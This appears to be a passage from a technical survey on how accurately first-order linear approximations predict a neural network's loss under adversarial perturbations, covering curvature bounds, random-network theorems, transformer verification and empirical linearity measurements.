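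## What limits the error of the linear approximation?

The linearised loss holds the input gradient constant over the budget, so its error depends on how much the gradient changes between x and x + δ. For a short step δ, that change is about Hδ, where H is the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. The norm ‖H‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of H, which is the most that H can stretch a unit vector.

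### The remainder bound

Suppose that ‖H‖ is at most M everywhere in an L2 ball of radius ε around x. Move from x to x + δ in a straight line, with t running from 0 to 1. At x + tδ the gradient differs from g by at most Mt‖δ‖, so the slope of the loss along the path differs from g·δ by at most Mt‖δ‖². Integrating over t gives

|L(x + δ) − L(x) − g·δ| ≤ M‖δ‖²/2 ≤ Mε²/2

In *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024) state the same bound for any loss whose gradient changes by at most M times the distance moved, so the loss does not need to have second derivatives everywhere.

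The bound also limits how far the linearised maximiser δ̂ can fall short of the true worst perturbation δ\*:

L(x + δ\*) ≤ L(x) + g·δ\* + Mε²/2 ≤ L(x) + g·δ̂ + Mε²/2 ≤ L(x + δ̂) + Mε²

The middle step holds because δ̂ maximises the linearised loss, and the outer steps each use the remainder bound once. The loss at δ̂ is therefore within Mε² of the worst case. Suppose the loss changes by ca − a² + b² when the input moves by (a, b), where c is a tiny positive number, so that M = 2. With a budget of ε = 1, δ̂ = (1, 0) changes the loss by about −1, while (0, 1) raises it by 1. The difference approaches Mε² = 2 as c shrinks to zero.

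Halving ε halves the predicted rise, ε‖g‖₂, but divides both bounds by four. The shortfall is at most a fraction Mε/‖g‖₂ of the predicted rise, so a small gradient is as much of a problem as a large Hessian.

### How curvature builds up through the layers

For two functions of a single number, the chain and product rules give

(f₂∘f₁)″ = f₂″ · (f₁′)² + f₂′ · f₁″

The error from the curvature of f₂ is proportional to the square of how much f₁ amplifies the perturbation, because this error is quadratic in the size of the perturbation that reaches f₂. The error from the curvature of f₁ is proportional to how much f₂ amplifies it.

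The same pattern holds for a network of L layers. Let δ\_k be the perturbation at the output of layer k, to first order, with δ₀ = δ, and let a\_k be the adjoint there. Then

δᵀHδ = Σ\_k a\_k · f\_k″[δ\_(k−1), δ\_(k−1)] + δ\_Lᵀ H\_out δ\_L

where f\_k″[u, u] is the second derivative of layer k in the direction u, and H\_out is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the logits. Each δ\_(k−1) contains the growth before layer k and appears twice. The adjoint contains the growth after it. In a residual step only the branch contributes curvature of its own, since the copied hidden state is linear.

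Suppose every layer multiplies a perturbation by s and has second derivative c. Layer k then contributes c · s^(2(k−1)) · s^(L−k) to the network's total curvature, while the slope of the whole network is s^L. For 24 layers, the ratio of total curvature to slope is about 10c when s = 0.9, 24c when s = 1 and 80c when s = 1.1. At a given budget, the relative error grows in proportion to depth even when layers leave the perturbation's size unchanged, and much faster when they amplify it. This calculation assumes that every layer's curvature has the same sign. In a real network some of the terms cancel, so bounding each term separately overstates the total, for the same reason that multiplying layer norms does.

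In the earlier two-token example, if the loss is token 1's output from the residual step, its Hessian at the clean input has rows (0.816, −0.605) and (−0.605, 0.302). When x₁ rises by 0.1, the linear approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 0.212. Curvature should add about ½ × 0.816 × 0.01 = 0.004, and the true increase is 0.216.

The error also depends on the sign of the curvature. If H has no negative eigenvalues anywhere in the ball, the linearised loss never overestimates the true loss, and the true loss has a maximum on the ball's boundary. For cross-entropy, the H\_out term never has negative eigenvalues. Mehouachi and Jabari, who split the Hessian at the output probabilities instead of the logits, argue that the positive part comes to dominate as training reduces the prediction errors. Their plots for a few CIFAR-10 training images look convex after ten epochs.

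The argument is incomplete because better predictions alone do not make the positive term outweigh the curvature term. With two classes and probability q on the wrong one, the positive term has weight q(1 − q) and the curvature of the logits has weight q. Both weights vanish at the same rate as q approaches zero.

### Why an L∞ budget strains the approximation

Moving each of d coordinates by ε produces a perturbation of L2 length ε√d, so the remainder bound becomes Mdε²/2, where M now applies to the larger region. An ImageNet photograph cropped to the usual 224 × 224 pixels has d = 150,528 colour values, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

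| Images | Budget | Greatest L2 length | Remainder bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.125M |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 1.74 | 1.51M |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 6.09 | 18.5M |
| ImageNet | L∞, 8/255 | 12.17 | 74.1M |

M differs between networks, so the rows for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are not directly comparable. But on CIFAR-10 alone, replacing the usual L2 budget with the usual L∞ budget makes the bound at least 12 times larger. At the same ε, norms between L2 and L∞ allow only shorter perturbations than L∞ does. Mehouachi and Jabari give the greatest L2 length of an Lp perturbation as εd^(1/2 − 1/p), which is about 0.23 for an L4 perturbation on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255.

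The sign step also achieves a larger predicted rise, ε‖g‖₁, so the relative error grows less sharply than the table suggests. If θ is the angle between g and sign(g), the bound divided by the predicted rise is

Mε√d / (2‖g‖₂ cos θ)

When the gradient is concentrated in a few entries, cos θ is small. If the non-zero entries are normally distributed, reducing their share from 100% to 1% lowers cos θ from about 0.80 to 0.08 and makes the relative bound ten times larger.

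These figures are all worst cases. The error reaches the bound only if δ lies along an eigenvector of H whose eigenvalue has magnitude M throughout the path. A sign vector can lie along that eigenvector only if the eigenvector's entries all have the same magnitude. Errors in trained networks can therefore be much smaller than the bound, but finding out whether they are requires measurement.

### When repeated steps reach the true maximum

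If the worst perturbation lies on the boundary of an L2 ball and the gradient there is not zero, the gradient must point straight outwards. Otherwise the loss would rise as one slid along the boundary. So δ\* satisfies

δ\* = F(δ\*), where F(δ) = ε ∇L(x + δ) / ‖∇L(x + δ)‖₂

This is the closed form for the linearised maximiser, with the gradient taken at the perturbed input instead of the clean one. Starting from zero, F(0) is δ̂, F(δ̂) uses the gradient at x + δ̂, and so on. The procedure is PGD with an infinitely large step. Mehouachi and Jabari prove that it converges if

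K = 2ε‖H‖ / ‖g‖₂ < 1

where ‖H‖ is the largest value of the Hessian norm in the ball, written M above. Within the ball, the gradient can change by at most Mε, so its length stays at or above ‖g‖₂(1 − K/2). Its direction therefore cannot turn too quickly, and applying F to any two perturbations multiplies the distance between them by at most K/(2 − K). When K is below 1, this factor is too. F then has exactly one fixed point, and repeated steps approach it from any start in the ball. For K = 0.5 the factor is 1/3, so δ̂ is within ε/3 of the fixed point and the next step is within ε/9.

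Mehouachi and Jabari assume convexity to show that the maximum lies on the boundary, but K < 1 is enough. Under this condition, the gradient cannot vanish inside the ball, so no maximum can lie there, and the unique fixed point must be the global maximum. The earlier bounds also imply that the linearisation error is at most K/4 of the predicted rise, and the shortfall of δ̂ is at most K/2 of it.

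The two-token example satisfies the condition for an L2 budget of 0.5. The Hessian norm reaches about 1.4 in the ball and ‖g‖₂ is 2.13, so K is about 0.66.

| Step | δ | Rise in the true loss |
|---|---|---|
| F(0) | (0.4997, 0.0170) | 1.1235 |
| Limit | (0.4995, −0.0216) | 1.1269 |

One step loses only 0.0034, although the general bound Mε² allows up to 0.35. The sign step worked out earlier, under an L∞ budget of 0.5, loses 0.087 because the small derivative for x₂ changes sign, so the full-sized move in x₂ goes in the wrong direction.

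δ̂ can be accurate even when K is above 1. In logistic regression, δ̂ is always exact, but K is about 167 for the earlier confident prediction, where the lead is 4 and a perturbation within the budget can reduce it by 6.

When K is above 1, the iteration can also converge without finding the maximum. For example, if the loss change is 3a − a² + b² and the budget is 1, then K = 4/3. The first step from zero goes to (1, 0), where the gradient still points straight outwards, so the iteration stops there with a loss increase of 2. The maximum increase is 2.125, at (0.75, ±0.66).

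The condition is difficult to check because doing so requires the Hessian norm over the whole ball. Computing the norm only at x takes much less work but may miss sharp curvature nearby. A favourable K also applies only to one input and one set of weights.

For norms with p between 2 and ∞, F can change infinitely fast as a gradient entry passes through zero. Mehouachi and Jabari therefore also assume that every entry stays away from zero on the boundary of the budget, and their algorithm adds a small constant to the gradient magnitudes. Under an L∞ budget, FGSM is exact if no gradient entry changes sign anywhere in the budget, because the loss then only rises or only falls along each coordinate. This condition is hard to meet with thousands of pixel values, many of which have gradients near zero.

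### Kinks instead of curvature

In a plain ReLU network, the logits are affine until the perturbation makes a unit switch on or off. Up to that point, all the error in the linearised loss comes from H\_out. When a unit switches, the gradient jumps, so no finite M covers a region that contains the switch. Even then, the error is at most ‖δ‖ times the largest change in the gradient within distance ‖δ‖ of x.

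A single switch at distance s along the path, which changes the slope by j, causes no error before s and an error of j(‖δ‖ − s) beyond it. If the path instead crosses many evenly spaced switches, ρ per unit of distance, and each raises the slope by j, the total error is about ρj‖δ‖²/2, the same as for a smooth function with M = ρj. Smooth activations such as GELU spread each jump in slope over a short interval. The difference between smooth and ReLU networks therefore matters most for perturbations small enough to cross few switches.

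Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, split the change in a ReLU network's gradient between two inputs into one term per layer. The term for layer j is the product of the Jacobian of the layers before it, a matrix marking the units in layer j that switch on or off between the two inputs, and the Jacobian of the layers after it. As with smooth curvature, growth through the earlier layers affects the term in two ways. It multiplies the term directly, and it moves the hidden state further, so more units switch.

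### One gradient step in random networks

For networks with random weights, the gradient changes so little near a typical input that a single step can change the answer. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) considers a network with one hidden layer of k units, d inputs and input vectors of length √d. With high probability, the output and the length of its gradient are both of constant size as d grows, while the Hessian norm is only about 1/√d, apart from logarithmic factors. A step of constant length therefore reverses the sign of the output, and the gradient barely changes along it. K, computed for this output instead of a loss, shrinks like 1/√d.

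The three main results differ in the networks that they cover.

| | Layers and activation | Conditions on width |
|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and colleagues, smooth case | One hidden layer; activation with a bounded slope that changes at a bounded rate | At least a constant, and less than exponential in d |
| Bubeck and colleagues, ReLU case | One hidden layer | From about d log² d to about exp(d^0.24) |
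| Bartlett and colleagues | Any fixed number of ReLU layers | The narrowest layer must exceed a power of the logarithm of the widest |

In each case the perturbation is about 1/√d of the input's length, times a constant that depends on the allowed probability of failure. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 inputs, 1/√d is 1.8%. In the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues, this constant grows exponentially with depth, and the power of the logarithm grows in proportion to depth. They also show that some limit on depth is unavoidable, because if depth grows as a suitable polynomial in d, a random ReLU network can, with constant probability, compute a nearly constant function, which leaves no nearby input with a different answer. How sensitivity falls between these two extremes remains open.

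Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, remove the upper limit on width. For one hidden layer, they require a continuous, non-constant activation whose slope grows no faster than a polynomial. As width and input dimension grow together at any relative rate, the probability that one gradient step reverses the output tends to one, and the relative length of the step tends to zero. They also prove a similar result for several layers. The earlier proofs establish that the function is almost linear throughout a ball, but theirs requires this only along the gradient direction, which is enough for an attack that moves only in that direction.

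These theorems support the linear explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed, but only for fully connected networks at initialisation, with no attention, normalisation or residual connections. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether training preserves the near-linearity. Adversarial training can change that property, since it produces networks that resist one-step attacks but fail against multi-step ones. The theorems also concern reversing the sign of an output, which is easier than finding the perturbation that maximises the loss.

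### What is proved for simplified transformers

The linearised maximiser is exact in one family of transformers. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) studies models whose attention has no softmax. The model classifies an unlabelled query from N labelled examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. A mask stops the tokens from attending to the query, so the output is w·z, where z is the query and w depends only on the examples. The loss decreases as the output moves towards the correct label, which is 1 or −1. The worst L2 perturbation of the query therefore has length equal to the budget and points along −w if the label is 1 or along w if it is −1, and PGD could not improve on it.

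This holds at any depth, but only because the attacker does not change the examples. A single attention layer multiplies three copies of the token matrix, so the output is not linear in the examples.

Kumano uses this to analyse what adversarial training learns. Each task has two classes with bell-shaped distributions, and all tasks share the same distributions up to a random rotation. The analysis requires at least r layers, where r is the number of distinct variances among the directions that carry the class signal, and a budget smaller than the distance from each class centre to the origin. Under these conditions, a model that minimises the adversarial loss over T training tasks comes within about 1/√T + 1/N of the lowest robust error achievable by any classifier, even on new tasks. If r is at least 2, ordinary training leaves a fixed gap from that lowest error, however much data it uses.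 An earlier paper by Kumano and colleagues covered only one layer and two feature sizes, and bounded the average margin instead of the error.

With softmax attention, the worst-case perturbation can no longer be found exactly, so Kumano had to use ten PGD steps to train six-layer transformers on real images. On unseen Caltech-256 classes, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. These figures are not comparable with the usual CIFAR-10 results because the perturbations changed a compressed representation of each image rather than its pixels.

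Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, keep the softmax but use only one attention layer, followed by a fixed linear output. One token in each input carries a class signal of length S and the rest are noise. The attacker may move every token by an L2 distance of up to τ. With enough data and a strong enough signal, the model behaves in three ways, depending on τ:

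- **τ up to about S/log d\_h**, where d\_h is the size of the queries and keys. Training proceeds much as it would without an attack, and the model learns to attend to the signal.
- **τ between that level and about S.** The perturbations cancel the updates that would favour the signal, so attention stays almost uniform. The model still learns to classify robustly, but it takes longer by a factor equal to the number of tokens and needs more data or a stronger signal.
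- **τ of at least S.** No classifier can have a robust error below 25%.

For small τ, after enough training, the largest value an attention weight can take within the perturbation budget is at most e/2 (about 1.36) times its smallest. The margin then falls by at most a constant times τ. This limits the harm from an attack but doesn't bound the linearisation error, because a change of up to 36% in the weights can still produce considerable curvature. For moderate τ the linear approximation is much better, because attention is uniform and averages the values, which makes the output almost linear in the tokens. However, the model then loses the benefit of attention.

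Zhang, Ding and colleagues assume in their proofs that each training step uses the exact worst perturbation, and in their main experiments they approximate it with 20 steps of PGD. Their results therefore do not show that training on δ̂ would follow the same path.

### Bounds that hold over the whole ball

Verification methods also replace a network with linear functions, but they do so to bound its output. A Taylor approximation matches the function and its slope at x and may be too high or too low elsewhere. A linear relaxation uses two planes, one that stays below the function throughout the allowed region and one that stays above it. For example, the tangent to eˣ at 0, which is 1 + x, is a lower bound between −1 and 1 because eˣ curves upwards. An upper bound needs another line, such as 1.543 + 1.175x, which meets the curve at both ends of the interval.

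Attention multiplies queries by keys and weights by values, and a perturbation can change both factors in each product. Suppose x lies within w\_x of its midpoint m\_x, and y within w\_y of m\_y. The Taylor approximation of xy at the midpoint is m\_y x + m\_x y − m\_x m\_y, and its error is (x − m\_x)(y − m\_y), which is at most w\_x w\_y in size. Shifting this plane up and down by w\_x w\_y therefore gives valid upper and lower bounds on xy. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) show that these planes belong to a family with the same average gap from xy, and choose the tilt that helps most with the property to be proved.

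A verifier combines such planes layer by layer to get a lower bound A·x + b on the correct class's lead over another class. The smallest value of this bound within the budget is A·x₀ + b − ε‖A‖\_q, where x₀ is the clean input and ‖·‖\_q is again the dual norm. The formula resembles the one for the linearised maximiser, but A comes from the bounding planes and is not the gradient. If the result is positive for every other class, no perturbation within the budget can change the prediction. Otherwise, an adversarial example may exist or the planes may be too loose. The relaxation gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, unlike an attack, which gives a lower bound.

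Softmax makes these bounds particularly loose. Zhang, Shen and colleagues report in *GaLileo* that earlier verifiers break it into exponentials, the reciprocal of their sum and a product, and bound each part separately. But each exponential also appears in the sum, and separate bounds ignore that connection. Suppose a token attends to two tokens whose scores each lie between −1 and 1. The weight on one of them, eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ), can only range from 0.12 to 0.88. If we bound the numerator and denominator separately, the range becomes 0.07 to 3.69, although no attention weight can exceed 1. Linear planes give tighter bounds than these simple intervals, but they are loose for the same reason. Later layers start from the wider ranges and widen them further.

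*GaLileo* instead bounds softmax as one function. Each weight rises with its own score and falls with every other score, so its extreme values occur at known corners of the region, and the method builds its planes from there. The following average certified radii are for models of width 128 on SST, a set of film-review sentences, when the attacker perturbs the embedding of one word under an L2 budget:

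| Layers | Softmax in separate parts | Softmax as one function |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.328 | 0.337 |
| 6 | 0.083 | 0.111 |
| 12 | 0.0037 | 0.0047 |

Better planes help, but the certified radius still shrinks about 70-fold between 3 and 12 layers. Some of that decline may reflect real vulnerability rather than accumulated looseness, but it is impossible to tell how much from these figures. The models are easier to verify than standard transformers because their normalisation omits the division by the standard deviation. Tuning the planes for products also has a modest effect. In three-layer models on Yelp reviews, Huang and colleagues raised the average certified L2 radius from 0.130 to 0.142, but the longest check took 100 seconds instead of 21.

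## How accurate is the approximation in trained networks?

The remainder bound requires the largest Hessian norm within the perturbation budget, which nobody can compute for a large trained network. Researchers instead evaluate the network at perturbed inputs and compare the results with the linear prediction. They use several measures, and the same network can look almost linear by one and far from linear by another.

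### Four measures

The most direct measure is the largest linearisation error within the budget:

γ = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − g·δ|

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* that the loss at x + δ can differ from the clean loss by at most |g·δ| + γ, where g is the gradient of the loss at x and γ is the largest error of the linear approximation within the budget. If g and γ are both small, no attack within the budget can raise the loss much. They search for γ with 50 gradient steps, which may miss a sharp peak in the error, so the measured value is a lower bound. A large γ does not necessarily help an attacker, because the error may be largest where the loss is lower than predicted.

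*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) defines gradient alignment as the average cosine between g and the gradient at x + η, where η is a random point in the L∞ box. It is 1 if the gradient's direction never changes and about 0 if gradients at nearby points are at right angles. Because it measures only direction, a loss that gets steeper without its gradient changing direction has an alignment of 1, even though the linearised loss underestimates the true loss.

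A measure that Rocamora and colleagues proposed in 2023 uses no gradients. It takes two random points η₁ and η₂ in the box and a random weight α between 0 and 1, and averages the square of

αL(x + η₁) + (1 − α)L(x + η₂) − L(x + αη₁ + (1 − α)η₂)

The three-point error is zero for a linear loss. It is a squared quantity, so a hundredfold drop in it corresponds to only a tenfold drop in the error of the loss.

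Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, linearises the logit of the predicted class instead of the loss, and divides the error of the linear prediction by the true logit at the perturbed input. This relative linearisation error makes networks with different output scales easier to compare, but it can become huge when the true logit is near zero.

### The measures on a small function

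Suppose the loss is a + b² when the input moves by (a, b). The gradient at the clean input is (1, 0), so the linear prediction is a and the error is b². With an L∞ budget of 1, FGSM moves the input by (1, 0) and reaches a loss of 1. The true maximum is 2, at (1, 1) and (1, −1).

| | Budget 1 | Budget 0.5 | Budget 1, loss × 10 | Budget 1, loss + 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error γ | 1 | 0.25 | 10 | 1 |
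| Gradient alignment | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Three-point error | 0.036 | 0.0022 | 3.6 | 0.036 |
| Relative error at the corner (ε, ε) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Neither multiplying the loss by 10 nor adding 8 to it changes the best perturbation. However, multiplying by 10 increases γ tenfold and the three-point error a hundredfold, and adding 8 reduces the relative error from 0.50 to 0.10. Adding a constant to every logit of a classifier has the same effect on their relative error, although the classifier's probabilities do not change.

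Averages over random points have a more serious weakness in high dimensions, where they can hide a large error at the worst-case point. Suppose the loss curves in only one direction, with Hessian eigenvalue M, and the entries of that eigenvector all have the same magnitude. The error at the corner of the box in this direction is Mdε²/2. The average error over random points in the box is Mε²/6, which is 3d times smaller. For a CIFAR-10 image, 3d is 9,216, and for a 224 × 224 photograph it is about 450,000. Gradient alignment and the three-point error can therefore both look excellent even when the network is badly non-linear in the direction an attack would take.

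### Convolutional networks

Mądry and colleagues noticed on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that adversarial perturbations correlate less with the gradient at the clean input as the budget grows. Andriushchenko and Flammarion later separated the effect of L2 length from that of the L∞ budget. They took a corner of the 8/255 box and set a growing share of its entries to zero, which shortens the perturbation in L2 but keeps its L∞ norm at 8/255. On 512 CIFAR-10 test images and a ResNet-18, the linearisation error depended strongly on the L2 length, as the remainder bound suggests. The error was also much higher when the corner came from FGSM than when it was random. Both patterns held for an ordinarily trained network and for a PGD-trained one. Qin and colleagues mention a likely reason for the higher FGSM error, which is that the loss curves most along its own gradient, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues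 had observed earlier.

Gomes's CIFAR-10 figures show how much robust training changes the accuracy of the linear approximation. They are cosines between the FGSM perturbation and one from ten steps of PGD.

| Training | Relative error, 8/255 | Relative error, 16/255 | Cosine, 8/255 | Cosine, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ResNet-18) | 3.85 | 30.2 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| PGD at 8/255 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
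| PGD at 16/255 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

If both perturbations lie at corners of the box, a cosine of 0.72 means that they have the same sign at 86% of the pixel values, and a cosine of 0.06 means 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance. FGSM nevertheless cut the ordinary network's accuracy from 97.5% to 43.0%, while PGD cut it to zero. A perturbation can therefore do considerable damage even when it bears little resemblance to the best one.

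Gomes also measured eleven published defences at 8/255. Nine had relative errors between 0.09 and 0.69. The other two had errors of 2.0 and 3.0, and they were also the two with clear signs of gradient masking, keeping 67.5% and 73.5% accuracy under PGD but only 39.0% under AutoAttack. A large error doesn't prove masking, though, because the ordinary network's error is even larger. The accuracies are all multiples of half a percentage point, so the test set probably held only about 200 images.

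The approximation's accuracy also depends on the number of PGD steps used in training. Qin and colleagues trained a 28-layer wide residual network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and tracked γ, the error of the linearised loss, on the training images. It was around 10 with one or two steps and around 0.1 with four or more. A classifier that gives ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.3, so an error of 10 makes the linearised loss useless as a prediction. The two-step figure may depend on the training recipe, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a robust network at the same perturbation budget using two steps, each half the size of the budget.

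Gradient alignment in a ResNet-18 was 0.85 before training, which fits the theorems on near-linearity in random networks. Under FGSM training it could fall from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch, a sign of catastrophic overfitting.

### Swin transformers before and after robust training

The most informative comparison for transformers is in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024). The paper compares three base-size models of Swin, a vision transformer that computes attention within small windows of the image and shifts the windows between layers. One was trained normally, one with a penalty on the L1 norm of its input gradient, and one adversarially with PGD-3. The perturbation budget was 4/255 in L∞. The three-point errors are means over 10,000 ImageNet images. The last column gives the Hessian norm divided by the L2 norm of the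 gradient, averaged over 3,200 images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Three-point error | Its square root | Hessian norm / gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.00355 | 0.060 | about 10,000 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 51.6% | 0.0000186 | 0.0043 | 2.15 |
| PGD-3 | 77.2% | 56.1% | 0.0000082 | 0.0029 | 2.17 |

The ordinary model's mean squared three-point error is about 190 times that of the model trained with the gradient penalty and 430 times that of the model trained with PGD-3. Taking square roots, which puts the errors in units of the loss, reduces these factors to 14 and 21. A few images with very large errors also inflate the ordinary model's mean, and the standard deviation of its squared errors is more than seven times their mean. Averaging the logarithms of the squared errors gives these images less influence and reduces the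 original factors to about 110 and 190.

Robust training makes Swin more linear, but the ordinary model is also fairly close to linear by this measure. The root-mean-square error of its linear approximation is 0.06, while a uniform guess among ImageNet's 1,000 classes has a loss of 6.9. Yet the same model misclassifies every image under AutoAttack. Its average Hessian norm is about a million, which suggests that both results occur because the loss curves sharply in a few directions that random sampling almost always misses.

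The Hessian figures also allow a rough check of the condition K < 1, which guarantees that repeated gradient steps reach the true maximum. If the ratio in the last column held throughout the budget, a robust Swin would meet the condition only for L2 budgets below about 0.23, and the ordinary model only for budgets below about 0.00005. A perturbation at 4/255 can reach an L2 norm of 6.09, so the guarantee covers neither model at that budget. The robust model may still be linear enough for the linearised maximiser to work well.

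The two robust models have almost identical Hessian ratios at the clean input, with PGD-3's slightly higher, but they differ away from it. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues followed the straight line from each of 1,000 clean images to its PGD-5 counterpart. A short way along these lines, curvature rose much more in the gradient-penalised model than in the PGD-3 model, and so did the loss further out. The L1 norm of the gradient increased along the lines in both models, which suggests that the linearised loss underestimates the increase in loss even after robust training.

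The gradient can still indicate which images are vulnerable. In a publicly available adversarially trained Swin of the same size, the L1 norm of the clean gradient averaged 11 on images that withstood PGD-10 and 76 on images that did not. Some of this gap probably comes from images that the model misclassified before any attack, since their gradients tend to be large in adversarially trained models.

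### Other measurements on images

A transformer's loss can rise more slowly under attack than a convolutional network's without being more linear. Paul and Chen (2021), in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, used PGD to attack a large vision transformer, ViT L-16, and a convolutional network of similar accuracy, BiT-m r101x3, on 100 ImageNet images that both classified correctly. The transformer's loss grew much more slowly from step to step. They read this as evidence of a smoother loss, but a smaller gradient would also slow the growth, even if both losses were perfectly linear. The budget was also only 0.002 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, which is about a quarter of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255 and one sixteenth of the Swin budget. The two models also differed in their optimisers and use of dropout, so attention may not explain the result.

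*How Local Is Local Enough?* (2026) studies image encoders, which turn a picture into a vector for other models to use. It measures how large a perturbation can become before an encoder's output departs from the linear prediction by more than a set tolerance, such as 10%. The study covers convolutional networks and transformers with supervised, self-supervised and image-and-text training. For most images, the linear range ended below the perturbation sizes used in practice, including those in a fast form of adversarial training. This suggests that the first-order formula may be inaccurate at ordinary budgets, but it could still predict the loss well, because the loss may ignore some of the directions in which the encoder's output deviates.

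The linear approximation also becomes less accurate with larger steps in the image encoders of multimodal chat models. *Semantic Router* (2025) starts from a fixed adversarial pattern and adds a photograph to it at increasing strength α. For Intern, the relative error of the linear prediction was at most 0.03 up to α = 1 but 0.16 at α = 2. For Qwen, it reached 0.85 at α = 50. Because the step here is the photograph rather than the adversarial pattern, these values of α do not translate into an adversarial budget.

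### Hidden states in language models

First-order predictions are much more accurate in several recent experiments on language models, but these use gentler changes than an attack would. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) studies patching, which replaces a hidden state with one from a different prompt and measures the change in the model's output. The first-order estimate of the effect was off by a median of 0.05% to 3.8%, depending on the model. These figures describe whole sets of prompts, so errors on individual prompts may partly cancel.

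The same work also tests whether the remaining error behaves as expected for a smooth function. On suitably balanced test sets, taking the derivative halfway through the replacement should halve the error and reverse its sign. The signs were opposite in 880 of 882 cases. Gemma-2-9B was the main exception to the good fit because it caps its final logits with κ tanh(o/κ), which flattens for large logits o. The highest measured effect exceeded the predicted maximum in 47 of 71 tasks with the cap and in none after it was removed.

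*Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) perturbs hidden states at different layers and compares the true change in the loss with two predictions, one using the gradient alone and one adding a quadratic term. For the cross-entropy loss, the two predictions were almost equally accurate over the range tested. But the quadratic term includes only the curvature of the output probabilities, carried back to the hidden state through the Jacobian. It omits the curvature of attention, normalisation and the feed-forward layers, so the comparison cannot show how much those matter.

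*Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) partially shrinks one token's hidden state at one block of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The median fall in the log-probability of the answer stayed within about 10% of the linear prediction. That median comes from only eight chains of reasoning about school mathematics problems, and covers only the tokens and blocks with the largest effects. Shrinking is also an unusually mild perturbation for a transformer, because the normalisation step before the next branch removes nearly all of it. It acts mainly by changing the weight of the old hidden state relative to what later branches add.

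These models had no adversarial training, so their figures should be compared with those for the ordinary Swin. The comparison does not show that language models are more linear than vision models, because the perturbations differ. A patch moves one hidden state towards another that the model produces naturally, while a worst-case attack on the embeddings can move every coordinate of every token in the most harmful direction.

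### Borrowing the formula from a linear transformer

If a transformer behaved like a simpler model with a known formula, an attacker could compute the perturbation from that formula without using the gradient. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) tests this on a regression task. Each prompt contains example pairs (x\_i, y\_i), where y\_i = w·x\_i for some hidden vector w, followed by a query x\_q. The model must predict w·x\_q from the examples.

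A trained transformer with one attention layer and no softmax makes the prediction

(1/M) Σ\_i y\_i x\_i·u, with u = Wx\_q

where M is the number of examples and W is a learned matrix. With everything else fixed, the prediction is exactly linear in any single x\_i. An attacker who may replace one of these vectors can therefore force any output t by choosing

x\_adv = M(t − r)u / (y‖u‖²)

Here y is the nonzero label of the replaced example, and r is the other examples' contribution to the prediction. The replacement lies along u, the direction of the prediction's gradient with respect to that x\_i, and is the shortest vector that reaches the target. A similar formula gives the label needed if the attacker changes y\_i instead. Neither formula limits the replacement's size or its distance from the original.

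In trained one-layer linear transformers, perturbations computed from the formulas moved the output almost exactly to the attacker's target. Anwar and colleagues then applied the same perturbations to standard GPT-2-style transformers, with softmax attention and feed-forward layers. At every depth they tried, from 2 to 16 layers (1.7 to 12.7 million parameters), the predictions moved far from the correct answer but missed the target.

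When Anwar and colleagues ran 100 gradient steps directly on an eight-layer model, changing a single x\_i brought its output very close to the target. The standard models were therefore vulnerable, but the linear transformer's formula did not find an effective perturbation. Even perturbations computed on another trained transformer can work poorly. Those computed on a model with three or six layers worked well on a model of the same depth trained from a different random start, but this transfer became steadily worse in deeper models.

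The experiment tests a fixed linear substitute for the whole network, which has to hold for large changes. Its results therefore aren't evidence against the first-order approximation of a model's own loss, which uses that model's own gradient. They are a reason to be cautious about exact results for linear transformers, including Kumano's, which may not carry over to the models people use.

### Gaps in depth and size

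For vision transformers under a standard adversarial budget, the comparison before and after robust training covers only the base size of Swin, which has 24 blocks and about 88 million parameters. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues give gradient norms for the next size up but no linearity errors. The language-model experiments include the much larger Gemma-2-9B, but they use patches and shrinking instead of worst-case perturbations and have no adversarially trained counterpart. Anwar and colleagues vary depth in a controlled way, from 2 to 16 layers, but they measure attack success and transfer between models, not linearisation error.

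There are no comparable figures for γ in large transformers, for how depth affects the error at a fixed budget, or for language models after adversarial training on their embeddings. Extrapolating from the existing figures is risky because curvature can build up from layer to layer, so an approximation that is accurate in 24 blocks could fail in 100.

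## Why can training on one linearised step fail?

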